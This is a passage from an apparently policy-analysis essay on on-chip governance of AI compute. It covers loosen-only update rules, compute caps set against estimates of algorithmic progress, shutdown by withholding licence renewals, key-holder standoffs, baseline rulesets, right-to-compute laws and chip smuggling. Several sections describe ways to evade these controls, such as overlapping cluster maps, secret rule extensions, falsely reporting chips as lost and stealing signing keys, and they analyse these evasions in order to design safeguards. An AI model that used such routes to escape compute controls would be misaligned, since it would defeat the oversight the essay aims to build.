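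AWS later designed a language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Its policies have no side effects or general loops, and the order of the rules makes no difference (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). A policy can add two quantities or multiply one by a fixed number, but it can't multiply two quantities. These restrictions let a solver in principle settle every comparison, and it never raises a false alarm. Comparisons in the paper's tests took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

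An SMT solver is far too large to store in a chip's unchangeable memory. Key holders could run the solver instead and attach its proof to the update, so the chip would need only a proof checker. This is the proof-carrying approach again, but proving that an update only loosens limits is a much clearer goal than proving that it is fair.

A chip could also avoid the solver entirely by accepting only two kinds of edit, adding a "permit" rule or deleting a "forbid" rule. Cedar denies every request unless a permit covers it, and a forbid overrides any permit, so neither edit can reduce what a policy allows. Checking for these edits would take a few lines of code. The check would reject some harmless rewrites, such as merging two permits into one, but key holders could tolerate that. This seems the best version of the loosen-only rule for a first generation of chips.

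Key holders could also choose a middle option between a floor for each number and a full loosen-only rule. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses "floor" policies for certain requirements. These are short Cedar policies, and any final policy must allow every request they allow. Key holders could promise owners a similar floor, for example that small jobs will always run, and stay free to tighten everything else.

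Comparing rules cannot reveal that a term means something different from what readers assume. Vatsa and colleagues describe an app in which a musician shares an album with her band. If the software records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download the album, and no later check will reveal the mistake. On a chip, the counting code described earlier, written to overcount, could likewise tighten a limit without any change to the wording of the rules.

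### Starting strict after an incident

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which a loosen-only rule might suit the people setting the rules as well as the owners. In it, a major incident convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous, but nobody knows how dangerous. Governments might then assume that any large computation is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The first ruleset would ban all workloads above a moderate number of operations, and updates would add exceptions for particular types of work.

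Almost all the world's existing chips would be unrestricted at first, so this is less drastic than it sounds. The new, restricted chips would go to data centres that run finished models on approved tasks. Frontier AI research would have paused because of the incident. As it resumed, it would gradually move to the new chips, and key holders would loosen the rules until the chips could handle almost all AI services and important work unrelated to AI.

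The scenario suits the technology because a chip can check a ban with a growing list of exceptions by looking for added permits. Owners would also know the strictest limits from the start, and would never have to fear an update that made their chips report to an authority.

This approach would work only if research paused for a long time and buyers accepted restricted chips while unrestricted ones were still in use. Outside an emergency, a company offered both would choose the unrestricted chip. Governments would have to control sales of new chips closely enough to remove that choice.

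### What key holders would give up

Without such an emergency, Aarne and Petrie would rather start with permissive rules and add restrictions if evidence confirms a particular risk. A loosen-only rule makes adding restrictions later impossible. For example, the mixture-of-experts loophole in a cap on network size would stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

Key holders also couldn't add new kinds of enforcement. If the first ruleset had no operating licences or location checks, a later update couldn't introduce them, because they would impose a new condition on work that chips could already do. Aarne and Petrie consider this a real limitation, even though it also protects against abuse.

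The third loss is the power to make owners install security patches. Suppose training runs are capped at 10²⁵ operations, but a bug lets a developer split a run between two clusters so that each counts only half the operations. The developer can then train with twice the cap. A patch would reduce what the developer can do in practice, so if updates are voluntary, those exploiting the bug would be the least likely to install the patch.

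A chip that compares rulesets handles patches somewhat better. The patch changes the counting code and leaves the written rules alone, so it passes the comparison. But the new code would need the kind of proof described earlier, showing that it never overcounts. Something also has to make the owner install the patch. An expiry date would do that, but it can also become a hidden way to tighten the rules.

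Key holders could respond to new risks only by selling stricter chips. The loosen-only rule protects chips already in use, but the next generation could leave the factory with any ruleset. Tightening would take as long as replacing the hardware. In the meantime, companies with large stocks of old chips would have an advantage over newcomers, and the stricter the new chips were, the more valuable the old ones would become.

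### How low a permanent limit would have to start

The biggest drawback of a loosen-only rule is that it forbids tightening limits as AI research progresses. Better algorithms and training data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that is safe today may not be safe in a few years. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less computation than the threshold allows, "then the threshold must be lowered".

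Key holders who could never lower the limit would have to set it low enough at the start. Let C be the amount of training computation that is safe today, g the factor by which the required computation falls each year, and L the number of years the limit has to last. The highest safe starting point is then:

```
limit = C / g^L
```

If C is 10²⁶ operations, g is 3 and L is 4, the limit has to start at 10²⁶ / 81, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. Four years is a reasonable value for L because a chip generation stays useful for frontier work for roughly that long after its successor appears.

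The value of g is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2 to 6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects similar figures, including an estimate that the computation needed to train language models to a fixed standard halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.7. Other recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for individual models that matched earlier ones with less computation, and finds yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The researchers consider this method quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

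Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* probably gives the most useful single estimate. It reviews the other estimates and tries to allow for post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a capable assistant or reasoner. Its best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The table shows what several of these values would mean for a limit that has to last four years. The last column shows how quickly 1,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the peak speed of an Nvidia H100), would reach the limit.

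| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source of the value | Starting limit (operations) | Time for 1,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 72 days |
| 3-fold | The example above | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²² | 2.8 hours |
| 20-fold | MIRI's overall guess | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 16 seconds |

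Under Epoch AI's best guess, the limit would start 10,000 times below today's safe level, at about a thirtieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. At the high end of the interval, a single chip could reach the limit in under five hours, so the rule would ban nearly all serious training. The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 390,000, and key holders would have to choose a number in that range before they knew which end was right.

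Rearranging the formula gives the time a limit would last. A limit of 10²⁵, a tenth of the safe level, would last about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10 and seven months if g is 50.

The lower rows of the table may be too pessimistic. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains came from two changes in how developers design and train language models, which help large training runs much more than small ones. It estimates a total gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade at the largest scales, but perhaps only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, for runs of 10¹⁶ operations. If small runs benefit less, a low limit would stay safe for longer than the formula suggests. But Epoch AI notes that the experiments were tiny and that the researchers extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude.

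Better data may also help small runs more than better algorithms do. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the larger model's training computation. If the original rule counted only the final training run, a developer could keep using distillation to stay under the limit, and key holders could never change the rule to include the computation used to train the large model.

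Aarne and Petrie acknowledge the problem of algorithmic progress but reply that older chips without guarantee processors would cause it anyway. This reply is strongest in the early years, when tightening the rules on new chips would achieve little because many unrestricted chips would still be in use. It weakens as the old chips drop out of use, and by then several years of algorithmic progress would have accumulated.

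Governments could also try to slow the progress itself. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research. If those reduced g to 1.5, a four-year limit could start at about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of today's safe level. That would make a loosen-only rule far more practical, but it would replace a restriction on chips with one on research.

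### Tightening on a published schedule

Designers could avoid much of this cost by writing the tightening into the first ruleset. The cap might start at 10²⁶ operations and fall tenfold every year, reaching 10²² after four years. Buyers would know the schedule before they paid. Updates could slow or stop the fall but never speed it up, so the loosen-only test would become:

```
for every future date t:    new_cap(t) >= old_cap(t)
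```

Owners could do 10,000 times as much computation at the beginning as under a fixed limit of 10²², and no less at the end. Key holders could also wait for evidence and sign a schedule that lowers the limit more slowly if the computation needed turned out to fall only threefold a year.

The chip would need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back. Key holders would also gain some power from doing nothing, because the cap would keep falling until they signed an update. If every chip followed the same schedule, key holders could not use this power against one owner, but they could demand concessions from the whole industry in return for a signature.

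### Exempting everyone except one owner

A loosen-only rule does not by itself prevent targeting. Suppose that all the chips owned by the five invented companies in the earlier example start with a training cap of 10²⁵ operations. The key holders then sign an update that raises the cap to 10²⁷ for every serial number on a list. The list includes all the chips owned by Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, and none of Alder's.

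Every chip in the fleet accepts the update, because it doesn't reduce what any chip can do. Alder can still do as much training as before, but its competitors can now train with 100 times as much computation. In a fast-moving industry, this could ruin Alder as surely as a new restriction would.

Starting with a strict ruleset, as Aarne and Petrie describe, would make this form of targeting more powerful. If the first ruleset allows very little, almost all of a chip's value depends on later permissions, and whoever signs them can choose who benefits. With a permissive first ruleset, Alder would already have had most of what it needed.

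Combining the loosen-only rule with uniform rules fixes this. If the ruleset must treat every chip alike, key holders can't raise the cap for Birch without raising it for Alder. It takes both limits to guarantee that an owner's chips can never do less than they did before, or less than anyone else's chips of the same model.

Key holders could still use a proxy to target an owner, by exempting a type of workload that their friends use and the victim doesn't. For example, an exemption for clusters that pass data through switches would help most owners of Nvidia chips and leave out Google's grids of TPUs. Exceptions by type of work are central to the strict-start scenario, so designers could not simply ban them. A short list of permitted attributes would reduce the danger, but also the number of useful exceptions.

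### Ratchets in trade agreements

Governments have accepted loosen-only rules in trade. The European Commission's *Ratchet clause* gives the example of a country that promises to allow 30% foreign ownership of domestic companies and later decides on its own to allow 40%. Under a ratchet clause, the country can't then lower the limit below 40%.

Such clauses can bind governments unexpectedly. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries, applies a ratchet to each member's list of exceptions to the rules on services and investment. Vietnam's trade ministry explained in a letter, in a translation published by Thu Vien Phap Luat, that a country may make a listed exception more favourable to foreign companies but may not then withdraw the change. The other members let Vietnam wait three years before the ratchet applied.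 The ministry sent the letter to other ministries and to provincial and city governments in May 2022, a few months after the three years ended, to alert them to the ratchet, which it also called the principle of "no backwardness", according to WTO Center's *Official letter No. 2538/BCT-DB notes the Ratchet principle* (2022). Any of those bodies could have relaxed a rule as an experiment without realising that the change would be permanent.

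Critics object that ratchets constrain future governments. The Trade Justice Movement's *Trade and services* argues that once a country has opened an industry to foreign companies, a later government will find it hard to renationalise it. Supporters consider this an advantage because investors want protection from such reversals. Chip owners would likewise want a loosen-only rule to protect them from later tightening, but the public might object that it constrains future governments.

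Morita-Jaeger and Winters (2018) observe that commitments on trade in services "do not go very far" because governments want to keep their "policy space", the freedom to change regulations whenever they like. Key holders would probably be just as cautious about loosening limits that they could not tighten again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that allowing a certain type of training would bring benefits worth 10 a year if it is safe, which is 90% likely, and do harm worth 100 a year if it is not. If key holders can reverse a mistake after one year, the expected value over ten years is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, so they should allow it. If they can never reverse it, the value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so they should refuse. A rule intended to protect owners could therefore leave them with stricter limits than they would face if key holders were free to tighten them.

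Adding uniform rules strengthens this effect. Most-favoured-nation clauses in trade agreements work in a similar way, requiring a country to offer one partner whatever better terms it later gives another. CMS's *MFN OMG or NP*, a law firm's note written during Brexit, discusses the worry that such clauses would leave the EU at the "high water mark" of opening its services markets, though it notes that they have many exclusions. BasisPoint Insight's *Did India Concede Future Flexibility in the India-UK Trade Deal?* argues that a review clause in effect lets Britain benefit from any digital concessions India later makes to the EU. A key holder who wanted to permit research at one well-run laboratory would face the same difficulty, because every other laboratory would permanently get the same permission.

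Ratchet clauses in trade agreements are less rigid than a chip's loosen-only rule would be, in two ways. The CPTPP lets members list sensitive sectors in a second annex, where they can still add restrictions, and a member can leave the whole agreement with six months' notice. A fixed acceptance check on a chip allows no such withdrawal. Designers could copy the annex by applying the loosen-only rule to some parameters, such as the right to run finished models, while letting the training cap move up or down within a range.

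They could also copy Vietnam's delay. The fixed check might let key holders tighten the rules during a chip's first year, while the most serious bugs are being found, and accept only looser rules after that. Owners could be targeted during that year, but they would know exactly when that risk would end.

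## Shutdown by refusing to renew

If chips stop working without a new update or licence, key holders can get around every limit on the content of updates by sending nothing. Suppose a chip has a loosen-only rule and a permanent floor of 10²⁶ operations under its training cap. When its licence runs out, the acceptance check has nothing to test, and the set of workloads the chip allows is empty:

```
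Allowed(expired) = ∅
```

Refusing to renew a chip's licence is at least as strict as any ruleset, and nobody has to sign the refusal. It also leaves less evidence than a hostile update. A public log would show the update and who signed it, but a ministry that fails to send a licence can say it has a backlog.

Petrie and Aarne write that an update "or lack of update" could require approval from k of n parties, so that nobody could impose excessive restrictions alone. But when there is no update, the chip has no signatures to check, and its owner could block a signed order to stop. So if chips should stop only when at least k of n key holders want them to, designers have to let any n − k + 1 key holders keep them running. With seven key holders and k set at five, three signatures would have to be enough for a renewal.

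### Refusing one owner and refusing everyone

Key holders can cut off a single owner only if that owner needs something made for its chips alone, such as a device-specific licence or a reply from a landmark server. Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration requires neither. The expiry date is part of the update, and any owner who receives the next update can pass a copy to the others. Key holders would therefore have to withhold the update from everyone, which would stop the whole fleet.

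This is much safer for a company that a government dislikes, but a general shutdown hurts some owners more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A has 600,000 of the fleet's chips, B has 300,000 and C has 100,000, and that each chip earns $48 a day. A shutdown costs A $28.8 million a day and C only $4.8 million. C can hold out longer, and A might pay a lot to end the dispute. If C also owns older chips without guarantee processors, those keep running and become more valuable.

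In the most dangerous case Aarne and Petrie describe, a state has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips. It could then switch off its rivals' chips by refusing to sign any more updates, while continuing to use its own.

Some people might want every major state to be able to stop the fleet. Aarne and Petrie note that AI development could then continue only with the consent of all the main parties, a requirement one could justify if the technology threatens everyone. They think this would be most workable if the veto covered only chips used for research, while chips that run finished models could fall back on a baseline ruleset.

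### A standoff between three key holders

In a configuration that Aarne and Petrie consider simple and probably workable, every key holder must sign new rules, but if they can't all agree, a smaller number can extend the lifetime of the current ones. How easily key holders can cause a shutdown by refusing to renew depends heavily on how many signatures an extension needs.

Suppose A, B and C are the only key holders:

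- **1 January 2030:** Version 1 takes effect, with a training cap of 10²⁷ operations. It expires at the end of 31 March.
- **10 February:** Testers find that a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations can do serious harm.
- **20 February:** A and B sign version 2, which lowers the cap to 10²⁶. C refuses to sign unless A gives it access to A's best model.
- **31 March:** Version 1 expires, and version 2 still lacks C's signature.

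If one signature can extend the rules, any of the three states can keep version 1 in force until 30 June and then extend it again. C can't stop the chips by refusing to renew, so it has little bargaining power. But A and B can't pressure C by letting the rules expire, because C can extend them alone and keep the cap at 10²⁷ for as long as it likes.

If an extension takes two signatures, A and B can keep the chips running without C. If they both refuse to sign, every chip stops on 1 April, including their own. Threatening to refuse might persuade C to accept the lower cap, but A and B could also use the threat to make C hand over its technology. Aarne and Petrie warn that two of three key holders could collude in this way. They add that some people might see this leverage as useful if it forced the third state to share the benefits of AI or accept stronger safety rules.

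If an extension needs all three signatures, C alone can stop the fleet by refusing to sign. A and B have until midnight on 31 March to meet its demands.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals needed to stop the fleet | States needed to extend old rules secretly | Result on 1 April if C signs nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | A or B can keep the old cap in force |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | A and B together can keep the old cap in force |
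| 3 | 1 | 3 | Every chip stops |

In each row the two middle numbers add up to four. With n key holders they add up to n + 1, so any change that makes hostage-taking harder makes a secret extension easier. Adding key holders makes both harder. If four of seven can extend the rules, it takes four to stop the fleet and four to extend the rules secretly. But Aarne and Petrie point out that a larger group takes longer to agree unanimously on new rules, and that the member most willing to take risks has the final say.

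No extension rule helps when one state blocks a patch. If C has found a flaw that frees its own chips from the cap, it can refuse to sign the fix. A and B can then keep their chips running, but only under rules that C no longer has to obey.

### Old rules kept alive in secret

Suppose C does sign version 2 in March, and one signature is enough for an extension. C could also secretly extend version 1 for one of its own data centres and train there with up to 10²⁷ operations, while everyone else obeyed a cap of 10²⁶.

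One of Aarne and Petrie's remedies is to have chips with rollback protection attest to the version they are running, but C could then claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and couldn't report. The other remedies are to require more signatures for an extension, which has the drawbacks shown in the table, and to use signing devices that number their signatures.

The public log of updates would expose a secret extension and could also block it. A chip could be designed to accept an extension only if it appeared in the log and no newer ruleset came before it. The log would be short, so the extension file could include every entry since version 1. C's private extension would fail because version 2 would already be in the log. With this protection, requiring only one signature for an extension seems the best setting for guarding owners against a shutdown. That setting makes tougher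 rules harder to pass, but C could already veto those.

### Licences from any of several authorities

Operating licences can spread the power to refuse in the same way. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so an owner's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused. Suppose each of three governments has a 10% chance of refusing a certain company in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.1%. If they are close allies and follow one another's lead, it could be nearly 10%. The licensing authorities should therefore include governments that often disagree.

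This protects a company better against foreign governments than against its own. If its home government refused it a licence, the company could get one abroad, but the home government could ban the use of that licence or cut off the building's electricity. The government would at least have to act openly, under laws that the company could challenge in court.

The most lenient authority in effect sets the policy for everyone. If C reports 10,000 chips missing, A and B will want proof that those chips can't run, but C could license them itself. Every authority on the list would have to prove that it hadn't. Requiring two licences out of five would make this kind of cheating harder, and four governments would still have to refuse before an owner's chips stopped. (Petrie and colleagues also mention the opposite arrangement, in which all or most of the governments must sign. That suits control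 of dangerous work, but for general use of a chip it would let one government, or a few, shut an owner down.)

The deadline for installing new rules should again be set in the logged update rather than in the licence. Otherwise, an authority could let owners it favours stay on old rules.

Early renewal gives owners some warning. If a licence lasts 90 days and the authority issues a new one every 30, an owner who is refused still has at least 60 days to negotiate, sue or apply elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues propose something similar for developers who voluntarily bind their chips to a set of rules. Each developer would renew its commitment well before the old one ended, so the others would notice if one was planning to leave.

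### Computation that a chip always allows

All these arrangements still fail if enough authorities refuse to renew. A baseline ruleset, which the flexHEG reports compare to a "bill of rights", would then limit the damage. The reports propose that it allow any computation on a small enough cluster, as well as specific workloads that an authority has permanently approved.

A generous baseline would make several other protections less important. Aarne and Petrie think that if the baseline allowed most work other than research and development, a separate way of extending the rules might be unnecessary, because expiry would no longer be catastrophic. States might also accept majority voting more easily, since an outvoted state could revert to the baseline instead of obeying the new rules. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that any major state would agree to a system that could shut it out of frontier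 research indefinitely.

They also expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. Owners could refuse to update it, so nobody could reliably fix its flaws. A chip also has to work out for itself how large its cluster is.

### How a chip could check the size of its cluster

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to set up encrypted clusters that would provide most of this information. Before a job starts, the operator declares a map showing which chips will send data to which, with an ID for each chip. Each guarantee processor uses the map to look up the public keys of the chips it will send data to. It then generates a random session key and sends each of those chips a copy encrypted with that chip's public key. Other chips can't read the data it sends during the job.

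Each chip could count the IDs on the map and apply the baseline if there were, say, 16 or fewer. An operator might try to cheat by giving overlapping maps to different chips. For example, one map could list chips 1 to 16 and another chips 16 to 31, with chip 16 passing data between the two groups. To prevent this, chips could compare hashes of their maps when they exchange keys, and reject any chip whose hash differed.

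The lookup of public keys could bring back the problem the baseline is meant to solve. In one version, the processor requests permission and the keys from an outside governance system, which could withhold both. A baseline would therefore have to use the other version, in which each chip looks up the keys in a table stored locally. Even then, whoever supplied the table could leave out one company's chips. The manufacturer would usually supply it, but Petrie and Aarne suggest that for international use every party monitoring production should publish its own table, so that outsiders could compare them.

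The chips must also limit how much data leaves the cluster, because many small clusters with fast connections between them amount to a large one. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. An H100's fastest links to other chips carry about 900 gigabytes a second, so they could move it in less than a quarter of a second. A connection of one gigabit a second would take about 27 minutes. Such a connection is fast enough to send text to users but far too slow for ordinary training across clusters, which exchanges roughly this much data at every step. Some newer training methods exchange data hundreds of times less often, so the limit might have to be much lower.

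### How much to allow

A baseline that permits too much makes the rules easy to avoid, while one that permits too little is, in Petrie and Aarne's words, "almost the same" as having no baseline. Petrie and colleagues suggest setting the baseline near the amount of computing power that malicious people could get anyway, because restricting computing power below that level achieves little.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, a cluster of 16 chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, roughly 40% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A cluster of 1,000 could perform about 25 times GPT-3's total in the same time. Because nobody could lower the baseline later, it would become riskier every year as algorithms improved, as would a loosen-only cap. If algorithms improve at Epoch AI's best guess for the yearly rate, 16 chips four years from now could do what takes 160,000 today, so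 governments would want to set a low baseline from the start.

The form of the baseline affects who is protected. A limit of 16 chips per cluster would not affect a university with 16 chips. Alder, the invented company with 400,000 chips, could split them into 25,000 clusters and keep serving many models, but it could no longer train a large one. Petrie and Aarne also mention a baseline that slows each chip instead. If every chip ran at a tenth of its normal speed, Alder would still have the equivalent of 40,000 chips for a single training run, while the university would have the equivalent of fewer than two. A cap on cluster size protects ordinary users better, and it is also safer if large training runs are the main danger.

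### Workloads approved for good

This baseline would not cover a model that needs more than 16 chips. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest that authorities could sign certain workloads as safe, such as running a specific model with specific safeguards, or a common scientific simulation. The chip would check the signature and run the workload even without a valid licence.

If authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve AI to the public might never need a licence. Only owners who wanted to develop new models would have to apply, so refusals could affect far fewer companies.

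The permission is only useful here if it is permanent. If it expired, the authority could refuse to renew it, and the owner could block a message cancelling it. But Petrie and colleagues warn that people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release. If somebody found a way to strip out its safeguards, for example, chips would keep running it for the rest of their working lives. Petrie and colleagues also warn that states able to approve their own workloads could undermine the shared rules. Requiring signatures from several states would reduce that risk but make approvals harder to get.

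Approving models by name also favours the companies that made them. Suppose Alder's model has a permanent approval and Cedar's doesn't. If the licences stop, Cedar's customers have to switch to Alder. Even if the licences never stop, a hospital that can't risk an interruption has a reason to choose Alder from the start. A new company would be at a disadvantage until it got its own approval. So would anybody who had adapted an approved model, because changing a single parameter changes the hash and the approval would no longer apply.

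Key holders could therefore target Cedar by never approving its model. A published test open to every developer would help, as would letting any of several independent bodies grant approvals. A simpler rule would name no models and allow any below a certain size, though a chip might have difficulty detecting whether such a model was part of a larger system.

### What right-to-compute laws restrain

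Some American states have tried to protect computation by law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government restrictions on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This resembles strict scrutiny, the toughest test American courts apply to laws that limit constitutional rights. The act counts permits, conditions and administrative practices as government actions, so it would probably cover a state agency that required operating licences for chips.

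However, the act would do little against the key holders in most flexHEG proposals. It applies to state and local government and expressly leaves federal law unchanged. It doesn't mention private companies, so a manufacturer could still refuse a licence, and it doesn't bind foreign governments. Its list of compelling interests, which includes fraud and harmful deepfakes, is open-ended. Although its definition of government covers every branch of the state, a later legislature can repeal or override it because it is an ordinary statute.

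According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an early version of the bill included a shutdown requirement for critical AI systems, which legislators replaced with a duty to write a risk management policy.

Arizona's 2025 law is much narrower. The Arizona Legislature's *Prohibition on regulation of using computational power* stops cities and towns from restricting an individual's lawful use of computing power in a residence, so it does not protect data centres.

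Other states have considered bills like Montana's. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) lists New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, and reports that the bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would bind state agencies and local governments but exempts the legislature. A committee approved it, but the Ohio House had not passed it by August 2026. In New Hampshire, Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that the bill went to further study and did not become law.

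A constitutional amendment would come closer to a real bill of rights, because it would bind the legislature too. New Hampshire's House rejected one by voice vote in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The amendment would have provided that the right of individuals to use computing resources "shall not be infringed".

These laws and a baseline ruleset do share the idea that computation should be allowed unless someone justifies restricting it. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises the bill for moving the burden of proof from citizens to the government. An operating licence puts the burden on the owner, whose chips stop working unless an authority renews it. Critics think a broad right to compute goes too far. Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes what it considers abusive state limits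 on local government, told Route Fifty that protecting children, or older people vulnerable to scams, can justify restricting access to AI.

A court can weigh such reasons case by case, which a chip can't do. But a company whose licence had expired would have to wait for a judge while its chips couldn't run. A baseline ruleset would take effect at once, even against a federal agency or a foreign state.

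## What uniform rules give up, and narrow exceptions

If every chip must have the same rules, nobody can switch off a stolen chip or stop a single customer the police suspect of planning an attack. Petrie and colleagues want chips to be able to enforce rules partly because threats of punishment don't work on everyone. A terrorist group may not care about sanctions, and a powerful state may be able to withstand them. In such cases, control over particular chips might work where courts and treaties fail.

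### Smuggled and missing chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000, and the biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest a large flow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports.

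American prosecutors have brought several cases. In March 2026 they charged three people with conspiring to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Epoch AI puts the total at $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers sent to a front company, though the indictment states explicitly only that $510 million worth reached China.

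In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion from Malaysia. He also admitted that it had blacklisted Megaspeed over suspicious activity, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). Days later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment with the allegation, still unproven, that an executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

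Under uniform rules, an authority cannot stop a particular owner's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips had no guarantee processors, but if they had needed individual operating licences, an authority could have refused to renew them, and every chip would have stopped when its licence ran out.

However, they would still apply to the missing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the 50,000 chips equal about 111,000 H100s, which at peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten days. If every chip had a training cap at that level, the smuggled ones would too. Aarne and Petrie consider this a major advantage of on-chip enforcement, because the chip blocks a forbidden training run even where no authority can reach it. A government therefore gives up more by adopting uniform rules if it wants to keep AI chips away from a rival altogether than if it mainly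 wants to prevent dangerous training.

Even with the power to target particular owners, an authority would miss some smuggled chips, because it can refuse a licence only to chips it knows are missing. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of diverted computing power. The authority could also license only chips that regularly prove their location, but then it could shut down any owner by disputing the proof.

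The problem is harder between states, because a government might secretly be using chips it has reported lost. Aarne and Petrie point out that such a report is believable only if some chips really do go missing, and at present a great many do. Barnett warns that smuggled chips often lack the formal records investigators would use to trace them, and that enough untracked chips could make it infeasible to restrain AI development later. Under uniform rules, an honest government could not prove that it had disabled its lost chips.

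### Misuse that a chip can't recognise

A chip can't see a user's intent, so Aarne and Petrie consider letting a trusted third party supply that context. They note that this party would in effect gain the power to restrict individual users.

A uniform rule can cover some dangerous work. For example, a rule could block every ordinary chip from processing certain kinds of biological data, which would confine that research to controlled facilities, even for honest researchers.

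Even being able to disable one owner's chips may do little against small-scale misuse. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. Someone who needs only a few could use consumer graphics cards, which Aarne and Petrie expect any agreement to exempt. Disabling chips would matter more against an owner with thousands of them whose work breaks no technical rule.

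### Stolen keys and different laws

Someone who extracts the secret key that a guarantee processor uses to sign attestations can write software that impersonates the chip and signs false statements. Other chips might then send this software an encrypted AI model that a genuine chip would have protected. Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model this way. A design that treats every chip alike cannot take the obvious step of no longer trusting that one key.

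Countries also disagree about what to forbid. The EU's and California's training thresholds differ tenfold, so no single number in the ruleset can match both. Aarne and Petrie note that even within a country, people disagree about whether bias or misinformation makes a model unsafe. Adopting the strictest country's rule would impose its law on everyone else. It would be better to put only widely shared limits on the chip and let national regulators add to them. This fits Aarne and Petrie's advice to confine an international agreement to genuine threats to international security.

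### Why engineers update a few machines first

Uniform rules also conflict with staged releases. Operators normally try a change on a small part of a network before releasing it everywhere, so some machines temporarily run different software from the rest.

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, shows the danger of skipping that step. One of its tools estimates whether each visitor to a site is a person or a bot, using a file that lists the features to examine. Cloudflare produced a new version of the file every five minutes and sent it to every machine so the tool could keep up with new attacks.

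Cloudflare (2025) reports that at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 set in the software that read it. That software crashed across the network, and people visiting Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages.

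At first the network kept recovering and failing again because engineers were changing the database in stages, and each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The team initially suspected an attack. At 14:24 they stopped sending out new files, then manually installed an older one and restarted the affected software. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were working normally by 17:06.

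Cloudflare already had a procedure that could have limited the damage. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free plans. Configuration files skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. On 5 December, another instant change caused about 25 minutes of failures for 28% of the applications behind the network. Cloudflare has since extended gradual release to configuration changes. A machine that receives a bot-detection file it can't read now keeps using the old one.

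A policy update for AI chips is also a configuration file, and if every chip had to install it at once, an error in it could stop all of them. Recovery might take longer than it did after Cloudflare's outage, because someone would have to carry the corrected file into each isolated data centre. Letting chips keep the old rules would help only until those rules expired.

### Choosing the first chips by lottery

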